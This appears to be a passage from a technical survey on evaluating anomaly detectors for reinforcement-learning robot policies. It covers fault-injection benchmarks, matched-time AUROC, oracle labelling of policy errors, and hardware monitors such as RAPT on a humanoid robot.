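YRC-Bench measures how much an agent gains from its alarms, but it needs an expert for every task. The standard test of anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning doesn't. Researchers run a trained policy in a simulator, introduce a fault at a known time, and check whether the anomaly score rises. In the warehouse, they might add noise to the robot's wheel-speed reading after a minute of normal driving. They label every moment before the fault as normal and every moment after it as anomalous.

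The method produces thousands of labels with almost no effort, because nobody has to judge the robot's driving. The labels therefore contain no information about whether the robot drives well.

### Sensor faults and dynamics faults

Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. It uses seven standard simulations, including a pole on a cart, a lunar lander and several walking robots. For each simulation, they recorded 10,000 normal runs of a trained policy and 1,000 runs with each type of fault. The fault starts at a random moment and lasts until the end of the run.

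Four of the faults affect sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and noise that slowly grows. The other four change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and altered parts, such as a weaker engine. The policy receives the faulty readings, so even a sensor fault can change its actions.

The detectors predict future observations from past ones and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. Danesh and Fern also report the policy's average return under each fault. The table averages their figures over the four faults in each group, and also averages the AUROC over the detectors they tested.

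| Simulation | Normal return | Return, sensor faults | Return, dynamics faults | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 435 | 409 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Lunar lander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2,678 | 1,896 | 1,539 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

In the other three simulations too, the dynamics faults reduced the policy's return more but were harder for the detectors to find. The easiest faults to detect are therefore not necessarily the most damaging. These results are averages over whole groups of faults, so they don't show whether the highest anomaly scores within a run coincide with the policy's worst decisions.

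Danesh and Fern left out faults that make the robot fall or crash almost immediately, because detecting a crashed robot is trivial. This suits a test of early warning, but it means they chose how much damage the faults do. When they turned the detectors' scores into alarms, roughly 10% of normal moments triggered false alarms, which they consider far too many for practical use.

In the same year, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a detector to the policy's own features. They group the recorded states by the action that the policy chose, and compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features f(s) for each action c. A new state's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group:

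M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, as it did for the warehouse robot's ten features.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Atari games with three kinds of abnormal state: screens with random noise, screens from a different game, and adversarial screens. They made each adversarial screen by computing a small change that pushes the policy towards its least probable action. This comes closer to a policy error than the other two kinds do, although the least probable action isn't always bad and the change may be too small to make the policy choose that action. A screen from another game has no correct action, so the policy can't be right or wrong there. The paper nevertheless describes all abnormal states as beyond the policy's scope, which merges the two tasks that Guérin and colleagues distinguish.

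Tom Haider and colleagues (2023) moved the focus to changes in physics, such as altered gravity. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) treat PEDM as the best existing method and construct faults that it misses.

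They divide faults into sensory and semantic anomalies, which correspond closely to sensor and dynamics faults. Their main objection to earlier benchmarks is that the noise at each step was independent of earlier noise, whereas a smudge on a camera lens distorts successive images in the same way.

In their tests, the noise is therefore present from the start, and the fault changes only its pattern over time. Before the fault, the noise at each step is independent. Afterwards it follows a rule such as

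Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is fresh noise and φ is a number such as 0.95, so most of the last step's disturbance carries over to the next.

Their own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics of the last ten observations and measures how easily random splits of the data separate them from normal ones. When the noise affected the agent's observations, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59, not far above chance. DEXTER scored between 0.60 and 0.99 and was the best detector in 17 of 18 settings. But the ranking reversed on severe faults of the older kind in the cart-pole simulation, where PEDM scored at least 0.90 and DEXTER at most 0.71.

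### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench to compare detectors on a broader set of faults. They trained a Deep Q-Network to land a simulated spacecraft. This neural network estimates the Q-value of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The policy observes eight numbers: the lander's position and speed (two numbers each), its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The trained policy earns an average return of about 230, which counts as solving the task.

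Each run lasts up to 500 steps and the fault starts at step 166. The researchers used 20 runs per fault. They added five of the nine faults to recordings after the flight was over:

- random noise on all readings
- readings that randomly drop to zero
- readings shuffled in time
- a sudden jump in the average and spread of the readings
- readings that arrive up to ten steps late

They ran the other four live:

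- an engine that sometimes repeats an old action instead of obeying the policy
- movements that are too large by a constant factor
- the same enlargement, but only when the policy fires the main engine
- an enlargement that grows over 200 steps

Editing a recording can't reproduce a stuck engine, because the engine changes the lander's path and therefore everything the policy does next. Sensor noise would also change the policy's actions if the policy received the noisy readings, but in this benchmark it never does.

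The eight detectors include four that illustrate different ways of computing a score. PEDM uses M networks. Each outputs a range of possible next states, from which the detector draws K samples. The score is the squared distance between the real next state s′ and the closest sample:

z = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ′(m, k)‖²

For an autoencoder that compresses an observation x with a network f and reconstructs it with a network g, the score is

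z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Ensemble disagreement also uses M predictions of the next state, but it measures how far they lie from their own average s̄′:

z = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ′(m) − s̄′‖²

This last formula doesn't use the real next state. If the movements suddenly become too large while the lander is in a state that the training data covers well, the networks' predictions still agree and the score stays low. The score rises only once the lander reaches states that the training data covers less well.

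CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations over time. With e_t as the reading or prediction error at step t, ν as its normal average and k as an allowance for ordinary variation, the score is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Suppose ν is 1 and k is 0.5. If the error rises to 2 and stays there, the score grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after ten steps. A single error of 3 raises the score by 1.5, and three normal steps bring it back to zero. CUSUM is therefore better suited to lasting changes than to brief ones.

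### Why a clock would score well

A useless detector can get a perfect AUROC when the scores after a fault are compared with the scores before it in the same run. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, both label their data this way. If a detector's score is just the number of the current step, every step after the fault has a higher score than every step before it, so the AUROC is 1. Starting the fault at a random time doesn't help, since the steps after it still come later.

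Real detectors can benefit from the same effect. Later in the flight, the lander is closer to the ground and its legs begin to make contact, so the observations and their predictability change even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues measured the effect by labelling everything after step 166 of fault-free runs as anomalous. A detector that responds only to faults should score about 0.5 on this test. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81, and PEDM scored about 0.68. The effect can also lower a detector's result. A detector that estimates how common each state is in the normal data scored 0.38, because its anomaly scores tend to fall during a normal flight.

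Matched-time AUROC removes this advantage. The researchers pair each faulty run with a fault-free run that uses the same random seed, then compare the two runs' scores from step 166 onwards. A clock produces the same scores in both runs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Under this comparison, the average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 for Lyapunov divergence and from 0.94 to 0.87 for PEDM.

However, the runs match only in time. After a live fault, one lander may already be on the ground while the other is still in the air, and a difference in score may reflect this. Mittag and colleagues include such differences on purpose because they are consequences of the fault, but these differences don't show that the detector responds to the fault itself.

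### Easy and hard faults

The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault. "Window statistics" summarise recent observations, and "state density" estimates how common a state is. The false-alarm rate is the share of the twin's moments that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the moments after the fault. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raises an alarm at its own threshold, counted as 334 if it never does.

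| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings drop to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 1 |
| Readings shuffled | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden jump | Recording | State density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Late readings | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
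| Stuck engine | Live | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Enlarged movements | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Growing enlargement | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Enlargement with main engine only | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Four of the five recording faults are almost trivial to detect. Late readings are the exception because each one is an ordinary reading from an earlier moment. The live faults are harder to detect because the lander can stay in plausible states for a while.

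The table makes detection look better than it would be in practice because it picks the best detector separately for each fault, while an operator has to choose one before knowing what will go wrong. PEDM has the highest average across all nine faults, 0.874, but its alarms usually come near the end of the run or not at all. Its threshold is the highest score on a set of normal transitions, so a score can be clearly higher than the twin's and still be too low to trigger an alarm. With enlarged movements, window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but triggered an alarm after an average of 27 steps.

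The size of the fault matters at least as much as the detector. PEDM scored 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.608 when they were 1.15 times. All the results come from one policy in one simulation, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a definitive ranking.

### Running transitions backwards

The same researchers then tested a new detector more thoroughly in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, and another to work backwards from s′ and a to s. If q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the two models assign to what really happened, the detector computes

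i_t = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

Some normal events, such as a leg touching the ground, are hard to predict, so a model that works in only one direction may give them a high anomaly score. The researchers hoped such events would be hard to predict in both directions, so the difficulty would cancel out in the subtraction. The detector then measures how many standard deviations i_t lies from its normal average at the same step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

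The study compared 15 detectors in six simulations, with ten policies trained for each. The margins of error reflect differences between policies rather than between steps, because steps from the same policy are not independent.

They also chose the fault sizes before running any detector, because researchers who choose them after seeing the results can favour their own method, even unintentionally. They measured how much each fault setting changed the recorded data, then defined five severity tiers at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest change the fault could produce. They dropped a fault from a simulation if, for example, its effect shrank as the setting increased. Of the 54 combinations of fault and simulation, 39 qualified. Only random noise, readings that drop to zero, sudden jumps and stuck actuators qualified in all six simulations.

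On these four faults, the new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and it was over a hundred times faster. But the backward model, the detector's central idea, brought no measurable benefit. With the same calibration and smoothing, a version without it raised alarms significantly sooner, by about two steps, and its AUROC was not significantly different (0.002 higher). The irreversibility study recommends this simpler version.

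The improvement came from more mundane choices. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single one raised the AUROC by 0.040, using the action raised it by 0.010, and comparing each score with the normal average at the same step raised it by 0.009. That last comparison already corrects for moments that are usually hard to predict, which may explain why the backward model was unnecessary. The comparison also relies on runs following a similar schedule. Lander runs do, since the lander is usually near the ground by step 400, but a warehouse robot could be anywhere at that step.

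The study shows how much the evaluation method matters. Using the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and comparisons within the same run, but the gain was 0.010 with ten policies and matched times.

The 0.958 average excludes late readings and enlargements that depend on the action, the two hardest faults on the lander, because they failed to qualify in four of the six simulations. It should therefore not be read as a general success rate. In the lander simulation, the new detector scored only about 0.68 on late readings.

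### Severity is not the same as lost return

None of these four benchmarks defines the severity of an injected fault by how much worse it makes the policy perform. A benchmark that did would be more informative about policy errors.

| Benchmark | What determines severity | Relation to lost return |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Fixed settings that avoid an early crash | They report the return under each fault but don't use it to grade faults |
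| Nasvytis and colleagues | Return that agents lose when they train with uncorrelated noise | It grades the noise, but the fault is a change in the noise's pattern |
| OOD-RL-Bench | Size of the disturbance, in units specific to each fault | None |
| The irreversibility study | How much the fault changes the recorded data | None |

Nasvytis and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a fault harms the policy. Their light, medium and strong noise lowers the return by about 1%, 25% and 50%, but they measured these losses on agents trained with the noise. The fault makes the noise correlated without changing its strength, so these losses don't show how much the fault itself lowers the return.

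The irreversibility study measures a fault's severity in ways such as how far the readings differ from those of the fault-free twin, or how often the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. Three of the four faults behind its main results are edits to recordings of finished flights or games, so even the highest severity tier of these faults does not reduce the policy's return.

Grading faults by lost return would be an improvement, but it would still not identify policy errors. Danesh and Fern's lander earned a return of 214 under normal conditions and 81 with altered engines. Some of that loss may come from bad decisions, but even an optimal policy might earn less with those engines. Separating these causes requires comparing the policy's action with the best action available under the same fault.

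### A fault is not a policy error

All four benchmarks test whether a detector can predict the presence of a fault. When researchers add the fault to a recording, its presence is unrelated to the quality of the policy's decisions, because the policy had already chosen its actions.

Suppose the policy errs in 25 of the 500 steps of a flight, spread evenly over the run. The researchers then add noise to the recording from step 166 onward, and a perfect fault detector, with an AUROC of 1, flags all 334 noisy steps. About 17 of the errors fall in those steps, which gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 5% for policy errors. The detector predicts these errors no better than flagging 334 steps at random would on average.

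Live faults don't always cause policy errors. A completely stuck engine repeats the same action whatever the policy commands. Every command then has the same value, so the value gap is zero and the policy makes no errors, even if the lander crashes. An operator would still want an alarm, but for the engine failure rather than a policy error. Enlarged movements are more likely to reveal flaws in the policy, because the policy still controls the lander and may brake as if the movements were normal.

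A low AUROC is also inconclusive. Suppose enlarged movements cause errors only in the last 20 steps before landing, and a detector responds only in those steps. The detector flags every error and almost nothing else, but its AUROC is barely above 0.5 because its scores are similar to the twin's for most of the time after the fault.

These benchmarks are still useful for evaluating fault detectors. An engineer needs a fault detector to know whether a sensor has failed, whatever the policy is doing, but finding policy errors requires different labels.

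### How to measure the overlap

In a simulator, researchers could obtain those labels with the following procedure.

Evaluators fix the detector and its threshold before running the policy under the new conditions. They apply sensor faults before the policy acts, as Danesh and Fern do, so that the faults can influence its decisions. They also include harmless changes, such as a repainted floor. They record the alarms but don't act on them, since intervening would change which states the policy reaches.

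Next, the researchers draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged states. For each sampled state, they return the simulator to that moment and try every available action. After the first action, a strong agent trained under the new conditions takes over, and they use the average return to estimate the action's Q-value. If the value gap exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand, they count the state as a policy error.

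With four actions, 50 continuations per action and 400 states, this takes 80,000 simulated flights, which is manageable for a computer. The action with the highest estimate may owe part of its lead to luck, which makes the gap look too large. The researchers can avoid this by using half of the flights to pick the best action and the other half to measure the gap. The strong agent may also correct mistakes that the policy would never correct, such as running past the coin in CoinRun. Repeating the test with the policy in control after the first action would reveal these mistakes.

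Suppose the policy passes through 10,000 states and the detector flags 1,000 of them. The researchers label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged states.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Labelled | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Share of labelled states with an error | 30% | 2% | |
| Estimated errors among all states | 300 | 180 | 480 |

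Precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The researchers labelled one in five flagged states but only one in 45 unflagged ones, so calculating recall requires scaling up the errors in each sample. This gives about 300 errors in flagged states and 180 in unflagged ones, so the detector catches about 300 of 480, or about 62%. Using the unscaled counts would overstate recall at 94% (60 of 64), because it would underweight errors in unflagged states.

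As in the CoinRun experiment, random alarms provide a baseline. The base error rate is 480 out of 10,000, so 1,000 random alarms would have a precision of 4.8% and a recall of 10%. The detector catches about six times as many errors with the same number of alarms. This comparison requires no additional labels.

The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate. Finding four errors in 200 unflagged states gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55% to 5% for the true error rate, or between about 50 and 450 missed errors over 9,000 states. If the flagged states contain 300 errors, recall could plausibly be from 40% to 86%. The corresponding range for precision is only about 24% to 37%.

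Labelling more unflagged states would help most. If the researchers labelled 2,000 of them and found 40 errors, the estimate of recall would still be about 62%, but the range would narrow to roughly 55% to 70%. Labelling only the flagged states would take less work and give the same estimate of precision, but it would not show how many errors the detector misses.

All of these ranges assume the labelled states are independent. Two states a fraction of a second apart usually contain the same error or the same good decision, so 200 states from five flights carry much less information than 200 states from 200 flights. Where possible, the researchers should take each state from a different run. They should also repeat the test with several separately trained policies, as the irreversibility study does, because a detector that predicts one policy's errors may not predict another's.

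## Monitoring simulation-trained robots on real hardware

The labelling procedure just described relies on a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. A physical robot can't undo a fall, and every test takes real time and may break something. Even in normal operation, real motors respond a little later than simulated ones, joints have different friction, and sensors have different noise. These small differences may cause a detector fitted only on simulated nominal data to flag ordinary operation.

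Suppose a humanoid robot has 140 sensor readings, and a monitor raises an alarm when any of them exceeds its 99.99th percentile in simulation. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, 1.4% of time steps trigger a false alarm even in the simulator. At 50 steps per second, that is one false alarm every 1.4 seconds on average. If every reading on the real robot is half a standard deviation higher, the share rises to about 8.6%, or more than four false alarms per second.

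Engineers can correct for constant differences by running the policy on the real robot for a few minutes under normal conditions. They can then keep the simulator's model of normal behaviour and reset only the thresholds, or fit the whole detector to the real recordings. Either way, someone has to check that the policy behaved acceptably during those minutes, as with refitting the warehouse detector. If the robot drags its left foot throughout, the threshold for the left ankle will be set too high for the dragging to trigger an alarm.

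### A humanoid with a memory of normal movement

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) keep the simulated model and reset its thresholds. They used reinforcement learning to train policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to walk at a commanded velocity, perform two dances, and throw an object. The RAPT monitor runs alongside the policy and receives measurements of the robot's joints and body but no camera images. It processes each observation in 1.6 milliseconds, and a new one arrives every 20 milliseconds.

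The monitor consists of three neural networks in a row. The first expands roughly 140 readings into 256 numbers. The second, a recurrent network, combines these with a memory of earlier steps. The third compresses the result to 192 numbers and uses them to output an expected value μᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each reading i. For the dances and the throw, the monitor reconstructs the current readings from their compressed version, while for walking it predicts the next ones. Training uses only simulated normal runs and adds a little noise to the input, so the monitor can't succeed just by copying its input.

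The memory helps detect faults that produce normal readings in an abnormal sequence. For example, a knee may normally be bent or straight, but a knee sensor that reports the same angle for a second while the robot walks has probably frozen.

The anomaly score of a reading oᵢ is its negative log-likelihood:

ℓᵢ = (oᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2sᵢ²) + log sᵢ + ½ log 2π

The first term penalises a deviation more when the network predicted a small standard deviation. For a reading 0.3 away from its expected value, the term is 4.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1 but only 0.18 if it is 0.5. Readings from noisy joints can therefore vary more before they raise an alarm.

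During calibration, Munn and colleagues record the highest score mᵢ of each reading and the standard deviation σᵢ of its scores. They do the same for the average score over all readings, which gives m and σ. In operation, an alarm sounds if

ℓᵢ > mᵢ + 5σᵢ for any reading i, or the average score > m + 3σ

A separate range check raises an alarm if any reading leaves the range it had in normal operation, widened by 5% on each side in simulation and 20% on hardware.

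According to *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026), the description of the published data, the calibration run for walking on the real robot lasted about 2.3 minutes. Because the monitor uses a rule based on maxima, a single stumble during that run could make it less sensitive from then on. Munn and colleagues accept this risk because the usual alternative, a high percentile for each of so many readings, caused too many false alarms in practice.

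Using the largest score among the readings, instead of the mean, mattered more than any other design choice tested. Among 48 versions of the monitor compared at the same false-alarm rate, those that used the largest score caught 54% of disturbed episodes on average, while those that used the mean caught 40%. A weak motor may disturb only a few readings, and averaging them with more than a hundred normal ones hides the change, much as irrelevant features hid an important one in the Mahalanobis distance.

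### What a 0.5% false-alarm rate means

For the main test, Munn and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once for each task. Half ran normally, and each robot in the other half had one of 15 kinds of disturbance, including sensor faults, altered physics and communication errors. At a threshold where 0.5% of the normal episodes contained a false alarm, RAPT flagged 75% of the disturbed episodes. The best alternative, a recurrent autoencoder called LSTM-VAE, flagged 38%.

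The 37% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is a difference of 37 percentage points, so RAPT caught almost twice as many as LSTM-VAE. That figure compares RAPT without the range check to LSTM-VAE with it. When both used the range check, RAPT caught 72% and the gap was 34 points. The difference at such a strict threshold is larger than the AUROC values, 0.92 and 0.77, suggest.

A false alarm rate of 0.5% per episode is strict. In *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, a walking episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. If the steps were independent, only about one normal step in 200,000 could trigger an alarm. But an hour contains 180 such episodes, so a robot walking continuously would still stop unnecessarily about once an hour.

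Researchers also need many normal episodes to measure such a low rate. With only about 300 for one of the dances, the threshold depended on one or two episodes in which the robot nearly fell, so the researchers added 544 more. When RAPT was trained on a quarter of the data, it caught 57% of disturbed walking episodes instead of 70%, but its AUROC only fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Judged by AUROC alone, the extra training data would seem to make little difference.

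### Disturbed runs are not failed runs

Munn and colleagues also tested RAPT in 27 runs on the real robot. In 24 of them, the robot faced disturbances such as pushes, soft ground, extra weight, different footwear and obstacles.

| Detector | Disturbed runs flagged, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 6 |
| Isolation Forest | 7 |
| PatchAD | 10 |
| LSTM-VAE | 12 |
| Range check alone | 15 |
| RAPT alone | 16 |
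| RAPT with range check | 18 |

No detector raised an alarm in the three normal runs. The range check did surprisingly well, although it only compares each reading with a minimum and a maximum. It missed three runs that RAPT caught but caught two that RAPT missed. RAPT's advantage over simple rules on hardware was therefore much less clear than its advantage over other learned detectors in simulation.

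With the range check, RAPT caught 75% of the 24 disturbed runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 90%. With only three normal runs, the interval for the false-alarm rate is 0% to about 71%, so the hardware results can't confirm the 0.5% rate from the simulator. Confirming it would take about 600 normal runs without an alarm.

A run counts as positive if the researchers disturbed the robot, whether or not the policy then did anything wrong. A humanoid in unfamiliar shoes may walk well, and an alarm would still count as correct. The detections that Munn and colleagues list for RAPT include stumbles from which the robot recovered. In their simulated data, an episode counts as normal if nobody introduced a fault, even if the robot nearly falls, so a warning about the near-fall counts as a false alarm.

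The 75% is therefore the recall for disturbances, and the recall for policy errors could be quite different. Suppose the policy erred in 10 of the 24 disturbed runs and in none of the normal ones. If all six missed runs were among those 10, recall for policy errors would be 40%, and if none were, it would be 100%. Between 4 and 10 of the 18 runs with an alarm would have contained an error, so precision would be between 22% and 56%. Someone would have to review the robot's behaviour in each run to find out which ones contained policy errors.

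*RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* includes hardware recordings of 50 runs from a series of 78. The recordings don't include the time each fault began, so they can't be used to measure how early an alarm comes. Several contain at most 22 steps, less than half a second, because the fault toppled the robot at once. An alarm in such a run detects a fall that has already begun, but it may still help the robot fall more gently, which was one of the responses the researchers used.

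### A detector fitted on real images

Joint readings are little help in detecting a hand in front of the robot's camera. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) fitted a detector to real images instead of adjusting one from simulation. They used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the CoinRun experiment, to train a simulated arm to reach for a door handle, and varied the simulator's colours to prepare the arm for the real world. The real arm succeeded in 64% of 25 undisturbed attempts, compared with 4% when the policy was trained without the colour variation.

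The detector uses 3,700 nominal images from the camera on the arm's wrist. A neural network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and a new image's anomaly score is its distance from the most similar nominal image. Because the nominal images come from the real camera, the difference between simulated and real images can't cause false alarms.

Santhanam and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on 692 labelled images, a fifth of them anomalous. The anomalies included a hand or an object blocking the view and an arm that had strayed from its path. The later tests used similar anomalies. Dang and colleagues found that tuning a threshold on anomalies like those in the tests is very valuable for image monitors, but that such anomalies are rarely available. Santhanam and colleagues note that a threshold could also be set using normal images alone.

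On 467 further images, the detector had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 82.3%. These figures imply that it flagged 79 of the 96 anomalous images and 28 of the 371 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. At the detector's speed of 15 images per second, this would average about one false alarm per second of normal operation, although the false alarms are likely to come in bursts. Many came from motion blur caused by the arm's own movement. Fitting the detector on real data doesn't prevent these false alarms if the most abrupt movements are rare in the recordings.

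In one case the gripper hit the handle and the detector raised no alarm, apparently because the camera image was similar enough to those from a successful approach. A force sensor would probably have registered the collision, and Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound measurements.

Their labels are closer to labels of policy errors than RAPT's are, because some of the anomalies were deviations the policy itself produced. But a hand over the camera lens is still labeled an anomaly, even if the arm sensibly waits.

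### Does recovery prove that the alarm was right?

After an alarm, the arm first pauses for a few seconds. If the image still looks anomalous, the arm moves about two centimetres in a random direction. If that doesn't help, it restarts from a new position drawn from a distribution fitted to 45 starting positions that had led to success.

In 20 disturbed attempts, the policy never reached the handle on its own. With the detector and recovery, it succeeded in 15 of 20. Santhanam and colleagues also tried the method on a second arm, which puts a toy apple into a bowl using Octo, a general-purpose policy trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

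| Recovery step | Door handle: attempts | Door handle: successes | Bowl: attempts | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small random movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| New starting position | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

The improvement at the door is far too large to be luck, but well-timed alarms may not explain all of it. The last step gives the policy another attempt from a good starting position, and some of the disturbed attempts had begun where the camera couldn't see the handle. An arm with no detector that returned to a good start every ten seconds might also have reached the handle often. Santhanam and colleagues don't test this, so their experiment lacks a control like the CoinRun agent that asks for help at random.

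Octo succeeded in 48% of disturbed attempts without the detector and 60% with it, a difference of three successes in 25 attempts that could easily be chance. Without disturbances it succeeded in 56%, and most of its failures there happened because it dropped the apple too early or the apple bounced off the rim. The researchers conclude that the remaining failures in the disturbed attempts came from the same limits of the policy.

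False alarms do relatively little damage in this arrangement. The robot loses some of the time allowed for the attempt, then tries again. False alarms would be more harmful on a walking humanoid that responds to an alarm with a controlled fall.

### From alarms to named failure modes

A recovery gets the robot through one attempt, but the same problem can return in the next. To fix it permanently, engineers have to find out what caused the alarm. Munn and colleagues begin by finding the readings that raised RAPT's score, and when they did so. They take the last 200 steps before the alarm, or four seconds, and use a method called integrated gradients. Let F be the anomaly score at the alarm, x the recorded readings, and x′ a baseline recording. The contribution of a single reading at a single moment, xⱼ, is

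Aⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average of ∂F/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

The derivative measures how much the score changes with that reading. Averaging it along the whole path ensures that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the score is 2 for the baseline and 12 at the alarm, the contributions sum to 10, of which the left ankle might account for 6. A sudden push produces large contributions just before the alarm, while a slowly weakening motor produces contributions spread over the whole four seconds.

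These contributions go to a large language model, along with the movements of the joints and, for walking, the commanded velocity. The model chooses the most likely cause from 21 categories the researchers wrote in advance, without seeing any solved examples. In a test on 16 real failures, its first choice was correct for 12, or 75%, and the correct cause was among its top three for 14. Adding a single camera image raised these numbers to 14 and 16, because an image can show, for example, that the robot hit an obstacle rather than had a faulty motor.

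This is much better than guessing among 21 categories, but with 16 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. The test also included only runs that RAPT had detected and that had complete logs. Munn and colleagues present the diagnosis as an aid to an engineer's judgment.

The method explains the monitor's score but not the policy's action. If the ankle readings caused the alarm and the diagnosis is "soft ground", the engineer still doesn't know whether the policy stepped badly or did as well as possible on soft ground. A fixed list of categories also can't include a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

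Engineers can identify failure modes from individual diagnoses by grouping flagged episodes with similar contributions. An oracle then reviews a random sample from each group and counts the real policy errors. Where errors are common, the engineers look for the cause, ideally by recreating the situation and changing one thing at a time, as Gajcin and Dusparic do with their taxi. The engineers then fix the cause and rerun the policy to check whether both the errors and the alarms have gone.

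For example, suppose the warehouse robot has 300 flagged episodes that fall into three groups, and an expert watches 20 from each.

| Group | Flagged episodes | Errors among 20 reviewed | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green floor | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Glass door | 80 | 17 | 68 |
| Slow wheels on cold mornings | 40 | 3 | 6 |

The overall precision is only about 25%, but the engineers can still use the alarms to find the problem with the glass door. They can then add glass doors to the simulator and train the policy further. For the cold wheels, mechanical work may help more than further training. The green floor requires no change to the policy, so the engineers might add the green-floor recordings to the nominal data to stop the alarms. They should review more of these recordings first, because finding no errors in 20 episodes is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%,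 or about 25 errors in this group.

Alarms with similar contributions can have different causes, since soft ground and a weak ankle motor could both make the robot stumble in the same way. The review may then find errors in only part of the group, which is a reason to split it. Errors that raise no alarm don't appear in any group, so finding them requires oracle labels for unflagged states too.

Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure:

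| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Flag unusual episodes | Munn and colleagues and Santhanam and colleagues tested this on real robots |
| Name the cause of one alarm | Munn and colleagues tested this on 16 real failures |
| Group the alarms | Neither study tests this |
| Review a sample of each group | Neither study does this; Ramakrishnan and colleagues used oracle labels for single states in small games |
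| Repair the cause and test again | Munn and colleagues describe finding faulty settings but don't measure the effect of a repair |

The faulty settings were in the robot's wrists, where the controller corrected the joint positions too weakly. RAPT raised an alarm even though every reading stayed within its normal range. The alarm was useful but didn't point to a policy error, because the policy may have given the right commands to wrists that didn't follow them.

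### Ranking policies before they touch the robot

Mismatch between simulation and reality is a nuisance for a monitor like RAPT, but it can help engineers choose among policies. Engineers often train policies for hardware with domain randomization, varying textures, lighting and other properties of the simulator so that the real world looks like one more variation. They have to guess which variations will work, so they train many policies, and testing a single one on a real arm can take over an hour. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) rank the policies without running any of them on the robot.

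They trained 60 policies, three for each of 20 randomization settings, to lift a small cube with a robot arm. The policies learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and used camera images. For each policy, the researchers run the simulator and record the activations in one layer of its network. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the activations x as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds, each with its own average and covariance:

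p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

With one Gaussian, log p(x) falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance grows, so this method extends the classical score. Several Gaussians can describe activations that form separate clusters, perhaps one for approaching the cube and one for lifting it.

Next, the researchers show every policy the same M real images and compute the average log-likelihood of its activations:

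r = (log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_M)) / M

A high r means that the policy's features for the real images are similar to those for its training images. The second score, s, is the policy's performance on simulated scenes it didn't train on. The researchers rescale each score so that the lowest among the policies becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then multiply the two. A policy with s = 1 and r = 0.2 gets 0.2, while one with s = 0.7 and r = 0.8 gets 0.56 and ranks higher.

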